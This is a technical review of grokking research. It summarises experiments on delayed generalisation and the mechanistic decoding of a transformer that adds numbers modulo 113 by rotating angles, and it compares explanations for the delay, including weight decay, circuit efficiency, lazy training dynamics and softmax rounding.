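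In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) tested larger networks on addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the table with three to five seeds per setting. They required 99% accuracy on both the training and the test set. In a typical run, training accuracy reached 100% by step 1,000 and test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000.

Test accuracy had been stuck at about 20% for thousands of steps. Manir and Rupa describe this as near chance, although guessing would score about 1%. The network probably scored higher than that because it adds the embeddings of a and b, so it cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. About 20% of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse order, and a network that had only memorised would get those right.

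Networks with two hidden layers grokked in 4 of 5 runs, after delays of 20,000 to 210,000 steps. None of the 5 runs with four layers did, while networks with eight layers, and shortcuts between layers to stabilise training, grokked in 3 of 5. Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need such stabilisation. But the four-layer networks never reached 99% accuracy on the training set, so they had failed to memorise it. Four-layer networks without shortcuts worked well under other settings, in a comparison of activation functions that included GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU) and tanh (an S-shaped curve).

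| Activation function | Width 256, weight decay 0.002 | Width 512, weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| tanh | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The first column suggests that GELU prevents grokking, and the second suggests the opposite. The learning rate also differed between the columns, so the table cannot show which change caused the different results. A separate test varied only weight decay in the wider GELU network. At 0.00001, all three runs memorised but did not generalise within 400,000 steps. All three grokked at each value tested from 0.0001 to 0.001, and none could memorise at 0.002.

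Transformers grokked in all three runs at every weight decay tested from 0.1 to 5, but in none at 0.01. These weight decays aren't comparable with those for the other networks, because the two groups were trained with different algorithms. At each type's best weight decay, the average delay was 50,800 steps for transformers and 26,800 for the others. The transformers varied so much from seed to seed that five runs of each type give only a rough idea of the difference.

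Kataria's survey covers more settings, with one seed for each. Of 384 combinations, 28 became unstable, and 297 of the remaining 356 generalised within 150,000 steps. The share that generalised was below 60% at a weight decay of 0.1 and close to 100% at 1.0 and above. Kataria suggests a critical value near 1.0, but all 36 addition runs in Ootani's follow-up succeeded at 0.1, so any boundary must depend on the network and the task. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) found that most deeper networks, and most networks trained with cross-entropy, did not generalise without regularisation.

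A network can also fail to grok because it generalises too soon. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* reports ten runs with different seeds for each size of transformer on modular division. The main experiments used half of the table for training. Small transformers generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set, and only larger ones grokked consistently. With the larger tables at p = 193, 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in all ten runs.

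## How a transformer adds numbers modulo 113

The runs in the previous section show when networks generalise, but not what method they have learned. Nanda and colleagues used one transformer's weights and activations to work out its method.

Researchers have good reasons to start with modular addition, which Pearce and colleagues call the fruit fly of grokking. Polysemantic neurons make a large network hard to read, and it is hard to tell whether an explanation is right without a list of the network's features. Mathematicians understand modular addition completely, so researchers can work out which properties of the numbers would be useful and look for those. A network that has grokked the task answers almost every unseen example correctly, so it must have some general method to find. Researchers can also compare a proposed method with the network on every possible input, which nobody can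 do for photographs or sentences.

Large models sometimes seem to gain abilities suddenly, and Nanda and colleagues also wanted a measurement that changes gradually beforehand. They hoped to find one by first understanding the mechanism behind a sudden change.

The transformer has an embedding of 128 numbers for each token, four attention heads (copies of the attention calculation, each with its own weights) and one MLP layer with 512 ReLU neurons. Training ran for 40,000 epochs on about 3,830 of the possible pairs of numbers. The model soon fitted these pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

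### Numbers as angles

The trained network represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to ka/113 of a full turn. When k = 14, for example, each unit is 14/113 of a turn, or 44.6 degrees. Ignoring whole turns, 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1 degrees. These angles add up to 312.2 degrees, which is the angle for 7, the remainder when 50 + 70 = 120 is divided by 113. This works for every pair because 113 units make exactly 14 full turns, so subtracting 113 from a sum leaves its angle unchanged.

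The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Let w = 2πk/113, the angle in radians that corresponds to one unit. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). It looks these values up rather than computing them, because each of the 113 numbers has its own list of weights, where training can store them.

The attention and MLP layers then combine these values into the cosine and sine of the sum's angle:

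cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare this angle with the angle of each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the right-hand side is a weighted sum, which output weights can compute. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network does all this at five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies, and adds up the results:

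logit for c ≈ Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The constants αₖ set the weight of each frequency. The paper calls this algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, a calculation that splits any pattern into waves and measures the size of each.

### How the network multiplies

The middle step needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and a weighted sum cannot multiply two of its inputs together. Attention can. At the equals sign, each head takes a share A of its information from a and the remaining 1 − A from b, with almost nothing from the equals sign itself. In this network, A is a wave in both numbers. Apart from a shift in where the wave starts,

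A ≈ ½ + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb))

where γ is a constant. Formulas of this kind explain 98 to 99% of the variation in each head's attention. If a head carries sin(wa) from a and sin(wb) from b, its output is

A sin(wa) + (1 − A)sin(wb) = ½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + γ(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives −sin(w(a + b)), plus terms that depend on a alone or on b alone. The head has therefore produced one of the quantities the algorithm needs.

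Only two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The attention of the other two follows frequency 42 with opposite signs, so when one attends more to a, the other attends less to it by about the same amount. Because both heads carry nearly the same information, these differences cancel, and together the heads add the waves of a and b at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses two heads to amplify the embedding because weight decay keeps it small.

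The MLP layer has to form the remaining products, and it can do so because of its ReLU. ReLU(z) equals (z + |z|)/2, and the graph of |z| curves upwards on both sides of zero, roughly as z² does. If z = x + y, then z² = x² + 2xy + y², which contains the product xy. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a 512-neuron network without attention that added modulo 23. They trained it with ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network stayed perfectly accurate with |z|, z² and z⁴, which give the same result for z and −z. With z or z³, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

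Squaring also shows how neurons can combine to give a clean answer. Suppose a neuron adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), where the phase φ sets the starting point of its wave. The square of this sum is

2cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

The neuron's output weights vary with c as cos(wc + 2φ), so its phase at the output is double its phase at the input. Multiplying the square bracket by this gives the neuron's contribution to the logit for c:

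½cos(w(a + b − c)) + cos(wc + 2φ) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)

The useful term, cos(w(a + b − c)), does not contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron at that frequency. The other two terms vary between neurons and cancel if the phases are evenly spaced. He and colleagues found nearly even spacing in their trained network and compared the process to a majority vote among biased voters. The factor cos²(w(a − b)/2) remains and plays a part in rival algorithms for the task, which a later section covers. The transformer need not follow this method exactly, since its attention heads do some of the multiplying.

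### Why one frequency is not enough

We can score the example by hand, giving all five frequencies the same weight. The right answer to 50 + 70 is 7, and the table compares it with three wrong ones.

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
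| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The right answer, 7, scores 5, and its neighbour, 8, scores about −2. At frequency 14 alone, 15 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer, but frequency 35 rules it out. The closest competitors are 23 and 104, which are each 16 away from 7 modulo 113. They match well at three frequencies, but each one's total is still 2.4 below that of the right answer.

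A network that used only the lowest frequency, k = 1, would give 7 a score of 1 and its neighbours 6 and 8 a score of 0.998. A higher frequency would only change which two wrong answers score 0.998, because 113 is prime and the possible answers therefore always lie at 113 evenly spaced points on the circle.

A gap of 0.0015 is enough to get every answer right but too small for a low loss. The trained network's test loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. To match it, a network with five equally weighted frequencies would have to multiply the scores above by about 7, and a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 10,000. Weight decay penalizes such large multipliers. Pearce and colleagues give the same explanation for their smaller network, which added modulo 67 using frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26.

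The number of frequencies a network needs grows slowly with the modulus p. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. By their formula, four random frequencies for p = 113 have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum score. The five frequencies in the table give it a lead of nearly half the maximum. McCracken and colleagues also counted the frequencies in networks trained with many different moduli, and found that the number grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus.

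### Evidence from the weights and neurons

There are 56 possible frequencies, because k and 113 − k describe the same waves. When Nanda and colleagues took a Fourier transform of the embedding, only six frequencies were substantial, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. As functions of a and b, the logits could contain 12,769 Fourier components, but only 20 were substantial. These were the four products of a cosine or sine of a with a cosine or sine of b, at each of the five key frequencies.

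So much order is unlikely to arise by chance, but it doesn't show that the network adds angles. The weights connecting the neurons to the logits are better evidence. If the network follows the proposed algorithm, these weights should use only ten combinations of the 512 neurons, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Ten such combinations reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their overall size.

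The activations along each direction should vary as cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). These formulas explained between 93% and 98% of the variation. The coefficients also closely matched the trigonometric identities. For the cosine direction at frequency 14, the identity requires cos(wa)cos(wb) and sin(wa)sin(wb) to have equal and opposite coefficients, and the measured values were 44.6 and −43.6.

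For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), waves of a single frequency and their products explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 also affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency, and each of the other groups did the same with its own frequency.

### Evidence from ablation

A formula can fit a network's activations without capturing what matters for its answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore changed the network in several ways and measured the loss after each change.

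| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

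The last row shows that without these ten directions, the network does worse than guessing, since giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73. Keeping only these directions preserves the network's performance, so they pass the tests for both necessity and sufficiency described earlier. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it.

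Several changes even lowered the loss, which suggests that the parts of the network outside the algorithm mostly add noise. The size of this improvement matters little because the original loss was already tiny, but the improvement is evidence against the network relying on a method that the explanation leaves out.

Some details remain unexplained. The sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits, and the test that replaced 433 neurons left the other 79 unchanged. The explanation also omits a path that lets information bypass the MLP layer. Blocking that path raised the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, almost four times the original, but the network still answered every question correctly.

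Four more networks, trained with different seeds, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11. The algorithm also appeared in networks with two layers, with other moduli and with other amounts of training data, though the fit was sometimes worse. In a network trained on 80% of the table, a sum of cosines at its two key frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in the logits. The figure was 71 to 74% for networks trained with the lowest rate of dropout tested. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another and has no attention.

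### Reading a neuron as a wave

The neurons of frequency 14 are a useful comparison for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. With b fixed, the activation of one such neuron might follow cos(2π × 14a/113), with negative values set to zero. A different b or phase would change the numbers listed below but not the pattern.

| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
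| cos(2π × 14a/113) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.01 | −0.69 | −1.00 | −0.73 | −0.04 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The wave repeats about every eight numbers. Someone who collected the inputs with values above 0.9, as researchers collect the images that most excite a neuron, would get this list:

0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 49, 56, 57, 64, 65, 73, 81, 89, 97, 105

A single wave with a period of 113/14, or about 8.07, produces the whole list and also predicts the neuron's weaker responses to all the other numbers. Because the period is slightly longer than 8, the wave's peaks drift slowly away from the multiples of 8 and eventually come closer to the numbers just above them. As a result, the list seems to combine two categories, the multiples of 8 up to 64 and the numbers from 49 to 105 that are one more than a multiple of 8, which makes the neuron look polysemantic.

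McCracken and colleagues make the pattern easier to see by rearranging the inputs. For frequency 14 and modulus 113, their formula gives a step of 105, which is the same as going back 8. In that order (0, 105, 97, 89 and so on), the wave rises and falls only once over all 113 numbers. A similar rearrangement works for every frequency, so neurons that seemed to follow different patterns have the same shape. They call a run of neighbouring numbers in the new order an approximate coset, and prove that first-layer neurons that follow such waves are active only on these sets.

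*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) uses "monosemantic" for a neuron with a single frequency. The formula implies that such a neuron looks polysemantic when read number by number, though none of these papers reports this as a finding. The neuron looks polysemantic because the observer treats the inputs as separate items. A rotation like the one described earlier is not the cause, because the frequencies mostly line up with neurons.

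The evidence for the wave is stronger than the evidence for the V shape in InceptionV1. Researchers tested the wave formulas on all possible inputs, whereas the evidence for the V shape comes mainly from selected images. The outgoing weights also support the wave, since these neurons affect the logits almost entirely at their own frequency. Still, each neuron does only part of the computation. The network represents cos(w(a + b)) at frequency 14 as a direction across the neurons in the group, and each neuron also carries terms that cancel only when the network sums the whole group.

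Single-frequency neurons are common, but training doesn't always produce them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found one frequency in every neuron of a two-layer network trained on all pairs. He et al. found the same in their network and explained it as competition between frequencies within each neuron. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts with the largest waves and the best-matched phases at input and output grows fastest and eventually dominates.

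In narrower networks, McCracken and colleagues found neurons with a weaker second frequency. These neurons became less common as the networks got wider. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* shows that a one-neuron network doesn't have to settle on a single frequency.

### Two measures of progress

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could check how far the algorithm had developed in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two measures of this progress.

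- Restricted loss is the loss that remains when they keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, and remove everything else from the logits. It falls as the algorithm becomes able to answer without help from the rest of the network.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they remove only the key frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so this removal hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for examples it had memorised.

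Together with the ordinary losses, these measures divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

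For 8,000 epochs, the ordinary losses hardly changed while the network built the circuit that adds angles. The network gradually came to use this circuit even for examples it had already memorized. The sum of the squared weights fell during this phase, then fell more sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues take this as a sign that weight decay drives both phases. The next section describes experiments on that question.

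The test loss stayed high while a working circuit was forming because the memorising components also affect the logits for unseen pairs, where their contributions are essentially noise. Suppose the circuit puts the right answer's logit 5 above every other, but the memorising components add 10 to the logit of a wrong answer. The network gets that example wrong. If weight decay then shrinks the 10 to 4, the network gets it right, even though the circuit has not changed. Consistent with this, keeping only the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy at points in training before it had removed the noise itself.

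Restricted loss is an imperfect measure because the Fourier transform uses the logits for all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs, whose correct answers the network has memorised. Even a pure lookup table would therefore contain a faint trace of the key frequencies, and filtering out everything else would make that trace easier to see. But restricted loss stayed high throughout memorisation, so its later fall reflects a real change in the network. Excluded loss rose as restricted loss fell, which supports this conclusion.

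The paper also measured how unevenly the weights were distributed over the frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when the weights are spread equally over all the frequencies and approaches 1 when a few frequencies account for almost all of the weight. It stayed fairly flat during memorisation and rose sharply during cleanup, as the network removed the frequencies it wasn't using.

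### How far the three phases generalise

The runs with the other four seeds went through the same phases. All four had memorised their training examples by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

Frequencies within a network may also develop at different times. In Pearce and colleagues' network, the test loss plateaued briefly, then fell again at about step 45,000. At that point the phases of the frequency 7 neurons were becoming evenly spaced, and the neurons' combined output was getting closer to a clean wave.

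He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but with different boundaries. They trained their network on 75% of the table for addition modulo 23. In the memorisation stage, every frequency in a neuron grew, though at different speeds. In the next stage, the winning frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. In the last stage, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and test accuracy slowly approached 100%. The weight norm was therefore still rising when the test loss fell, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer the weights had already been shrinking for thousands of epochs. In both accounts, a gradual change underlies the late improvement.

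These measures also depend on hindsight. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers usually derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier training. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. It still requires knowing that the network will use waves, and neither version predicts when the test loss will drop. According to Barez and colleagues, grokking remains the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

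## Experiments on why generalisation comes late

The progress measures show a general method developing inside the transformer for thousands of epochs, but they don't explain why this takes so long. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each can be tested by changing part of the training setup, such as the size of the starting weights, the loss function or the way the computer rounds numbers. If the proposed cause is right, the change should lengthen, shorten or remove the delay.

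### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that the delay is the time it takes to shrink weights that are too large. They trained networks while holding the weight norm fixed, by rescaling the weights after every step. Above a certain norm, the training loss was close to zero, because large weights can fit the examples in many ways. The test loss was lowest in a middle range of norms and higher on either side. A network that starts above this range should therefore fit its training examples quickly, but improve on unseen ones only as its weights shrink. If weight decay of strength γ is the only thing changing the norm, it falls exponentially from its starting value w₀ to the value w꜀ at which the network generalises:

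delay ≈ ln(w₀/w꜀)/γ

They tested this on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its starting weights were twice the usual size, the network never generalised without weight decay, generalised late with a little, and sooner with more. Weight decay did not affect how long the network took to fit the training examples, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. When the starting weights were half the usual size, the network generalised quickly at every weight decay setting.

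Liu and colleagues then produced grokking on ordinary data by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set. A network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits instead of 60,000 fitted them quickly but improved on unseen digits much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise at about step 1,000, though less sharply. For a network trained on 200 molecules, with starting weights three times the usual size, the test loss dropped at about step 10,000. Grokking therefore does not require an exact mathematical rule. The molecule network had no weight decay, so something else must have helped it to generalise.

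Arithmetic networks grok even with ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because the right weight norm changes during training. While the embeddings are still randomly arranged, the later layers have to learn roughly p² separate cases. Once the embeddings are in order, the later layers need to learn only about p cases, and the weights that suited the earlier stage are too large. When they kept the norm small throughout training, the delay almost disappeared.

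### Two circuits that fit the same examples

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that smaller weights generalise better because a general method can produce equally large logits with a smaller weight norm than memorisation needs. They call such a method more efficient.

Suppose a network adding modulo 113 could use either of two circuits, and both put the right answer's logit 10 above all the others on every training example. Either circuit then gives a cross-entropy of about 0.005. Suppose also that the general circuit has a squared norm of 400, that the memorising circuit has a squared norm of 0.3 per stored example, and that weight decay adds 0.00005 times the squared norm to the loss. These invented numbers show how the comparison between the circuits depends on the amount of data.

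| Training examples | Total loss, memorising circuit | Total loss, general circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 + 0.015 = 0.020 | 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025 |
| 3,000 | 0.005 + 0.045 = 0.050 | 0.005 + 0.020 = 0.025 |

A network that has memorised 3,000 examples can still halve its total loss by switching from its memorising circuit to its generalising one, but a network that has memorised only 1,000 would gain nothing. The two circuits are equally efficient at about 1,333 examples, which Varma and colleagues would call the critical dataset size.

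For generalisation to come late, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. If it were only more efficient, the network could learn it first. The researchers checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that was right everywhere and one that was right only on the training examples. Training could adjust only how strongly each table contributed. The simulation grokked when the general table was more efficient and slower to learn. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when they let both tables develop at the same speed, the test loss fell with the training loss.

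They also measured efficiency in real transformers. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these could only memorise. The more examples these networks had to store, the larger the norm they needed to produce a given logit. Networks that relied almost entirely on the Fourier method needed the same norm however many examples they had seen. The efficiency of both kinds varied considerably from seed to seed.

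The most persuasive evidence is a confirmed prediction that a network can lose the general method after learning it. Varma and colleagues trained transformers on the whole addition table, then continued training them on only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. As they had predicted, the fall was sharp around a particular dataset size, and the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The continued training included no new examples that might have overwritten the general method, so the experiment rules out the view that a network keeps a general rule once it has learned one.

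Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, and test accuracy might settle at an intermediate level. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% test accuracy. These results are weaker evidence because the theory allows such an outcome but does not require it, and because they suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

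### Memorising neurons and generalising neurons

If a network contains two circuits, researchers should be able to remove one and keep the other. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made this easier in *To Grok or Not to Grok* by giving networks examples that no rule could fit. They trained networks with one hidden layer on half of a modular addition table, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the corrupted training set and the uncorrupted test set. It had learned the rule and memorised the exceptions, as Power and colleagues' transformer had.

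The researchers separated its neurons by how closely their weights followed a single wave. They took the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights and calculated

IPR = Σ|uₖ|⁴ / (Σ|uₖ|²)²

where uₖ is the size of component k. The inverse participation ratio, or IPR, is 1/n when the weights are spread equally over n components, so periodic neurons score high. The neurons fell into a high group and a low group. When the researchers removed neurons from the lowest score upwards, the network forgot the corrupted answers but stayed accurate on the test set. When they started from the highest score, test accuracy fell and the network still reproduced the corrupted answers. Rules and exceptions therefore stayed largely in separate neurons here, unlike the features and memorised examples that shared two dimensions in Jermyn's toy network.

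With weight decay, the network first learned the rule and memorised the training examples with wrong answers. It then abruptly began giving the correct sums for those examples, so its training accuracy dropped from 100% to about 65%, while its test accuracy stayed at 100%. Weight decay and dropout turned memorising neurons into periodic ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output.

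These results fit the idea that weight decay favours the efficient circuit. Doshi and colleagues' unregularised networks answered unseen questions correctly with all their memorising neurons intact, so generalising doesn't always require a cleanup phase like the one in Nanda and colleagues' transformer.

### Fitting the data without learning new features

Varma and colleagues leave open why the general circuit is slower to learn. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues offer a reason in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network is in the lazy regime if it fits its examples while its weights barely move from their random starting values w₀. Its output f is then almost a linear function of the change in the weights:

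f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. In the lazy regime, it acts as a fixed set of random features, and training only changes how much the network uses each one. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features. On this account, grokking happens when a network first fits the training set with its random features, which generalise badly, and later learns useful ones.

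Large starting weights make a network lazier, and so does multiplying its output by a large constant, α. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount. Changing α therefore tests the explanation without changing the weight norm. Kumar and colleagues took the handwritten-digit network that grokked because of its large starting weights and reduced only α. The delay shrank continuously and then vanished. Reducing α also removed the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had decoded.

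They also trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm rose. The test set had only about 53 pairs, but the same thing happened with other moduli and in a regression task where the answer was the square of a weighted sum. Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm.

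Whether and when a network generalises depends on its starting features as well as on how fast they change. In another experiment, the researchers chose targets that the network's random features fitted well, moderately or very badly. The network generalised at once when the fit was good, grokked when it was moderate, and never generalised with the data available when it was very bad. The theory does not yet predict how long the delay should be.

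*Position* (2025), a paper on simplified models of training, treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point. It lists ways to avoid the lazy regime: enlarging the target values, or shrinking the inputs, the starting weights or the output.

### When rounding stops the learning

Many networks trained with cross-entropy never generalise without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues traced this to the computer's arithmetic. If the right answer's logit leads the others, taken together, by a margin m, softmax gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). In the usual 32-bit format, the computer rounds 1 + e⁻ᵐ to 1 once m exceeds about 16.6. It then calculates a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0, and the example no longer contributes any gradient to the right answer's logit. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax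 collapse.

They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when collapse set in. It stopped later with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. With 40% of the table, the networks collapsed before making any progress. The researchers then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

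s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this change, called StableMax, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially as they did. Rounding had therefore prevented generalisation, and weight decay had helped by keeping the logits small.

Networks trained with StableMax can generalise, but they still do so late. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay to how easily a network can lower its loss by enlarging its logits, as in the two-neuron example at the start. They found that after memorisation, most of each training step only enlarged the logits. When they modified the training algorithm to remove this part of the step, networks generalised quickly, with no long period of memorisation.

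They also removed the delay by changing the inputs. They replaced each number's one-hot list of 113 entries with a random code of 14 binary digits, which makes individual pairs harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together. Modular addition therefore doesn't cause grokking by itself, although researchers have mostly studied grokking on that task.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) removes the rounding error without changing the loss. The fix calculates the gradient for the right answer's logit as minus the sum of the gradients for the others, so it never adds a tiny number to 1. In a transformer adding modulo 31 with weight decay, it made grokking happen earlier with all five seeds and raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100%. On a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, networks with ordinary cross-entropy reached 61%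 test accuracy, then fell to 23% when the margin reached the rounding limit. Networks with the fix went on to reach 85%.

An older explanation, proposed by Vimal Thilak and colleagues in 2022, linked grokking to slingshots, sudden spikes in the training loss that coincided with jumps in test accuracy. The training algorithm Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. While rounding hides the gradients, this average shrinks, so the step is enormous when a gradient reappears. Barron and colleagues' fix eliminated the spikes, and the networks with weight decay still grokked, but sooner. Slingshots can look helpful in some networks without weight decay, because the enlarged weights make later steps relatively smaller.

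Softmax collapse probably did not cause the delay in the previous section's transformer, because Nanda and colleagues computed the loss with 64-bit numbers, which allow a margin of about 36.7.

### Grokking outside neural networks

*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in a linear model with four weights, which shows that grokking does not require circuits or the learning of new features. The inputs were x, x², x³ and sin(100x), of which only x was useful, and there were two training points. The researchers set the starting weight on x to 0.0005 and the other three to 0.9. The model soon classified its training points correctly, but it did much worse on unseen points until about epoch 1,000 and caught up at about epoch 2,000. It did not grok when trained without weight decay.

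They also found grokking in Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a new point from similar training points. The loss for these models has an error term and a complexity term, and grokking disappeared when they removed the complexity term. They suggest that grokking can occur in any model if the search first reaches a complicated solution that fits the data and the complexity term then slowly moves it to a simpler one.

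A linear model's features never change, so when it groks, the cause cannot be a transition from the lazy to the rich regime. That transition therefore cannot explain every case of grokking. But the researchers had to choose the starting weights and data carefully, so the example is little evidence of how often neural networks grok without the transition.

Miller and colleagues also lengthened the delay in neural networks by adding 10 to 40 random binary digits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of digits. Irrelevant digits help a network to memorise, as in Pearce and colleagues' experiment, so this result complements the one with 14-digit codes.

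### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, return to the weight norm and try to predict the length of the delay. Their law is

T_grok − T_mem = Θ((1/γ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²))

Here T_mem and T_grok are the steps at which the network memorises and generalises, and ‖θ_mem‖² and ‖θ_post‖² are its squared weight norms after memorising and after grokking. The rate γ is the learning rate times the weight decay, or somewhat more for the algorithm AdamW. Θ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor. This is essentially the formula from *Omnigrok*, with a proof that under stated assumptions the delay can't be much shorter or longer than the formula predicts.

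The researchers tested the law in 293 runs. The delay was inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92), and it correlated with the logarithm of the norm ratio (r = 0.91). In 15 runs on a task where the norm rose after memorisation, there was no delay, as the law predicts.

The law predicts differences between settings better than differences between individual runs. For ten seeds with the same settings, the predicted delays averaged 1,251 steps and the measured delays averaged 1,000. The seed with the longest predicted delay, 1,368 steps, had one of the shortest measured delays, 800 steps. Forecasts made at the moment of memorisation, using a version of the law, were off by 34.6% on average.

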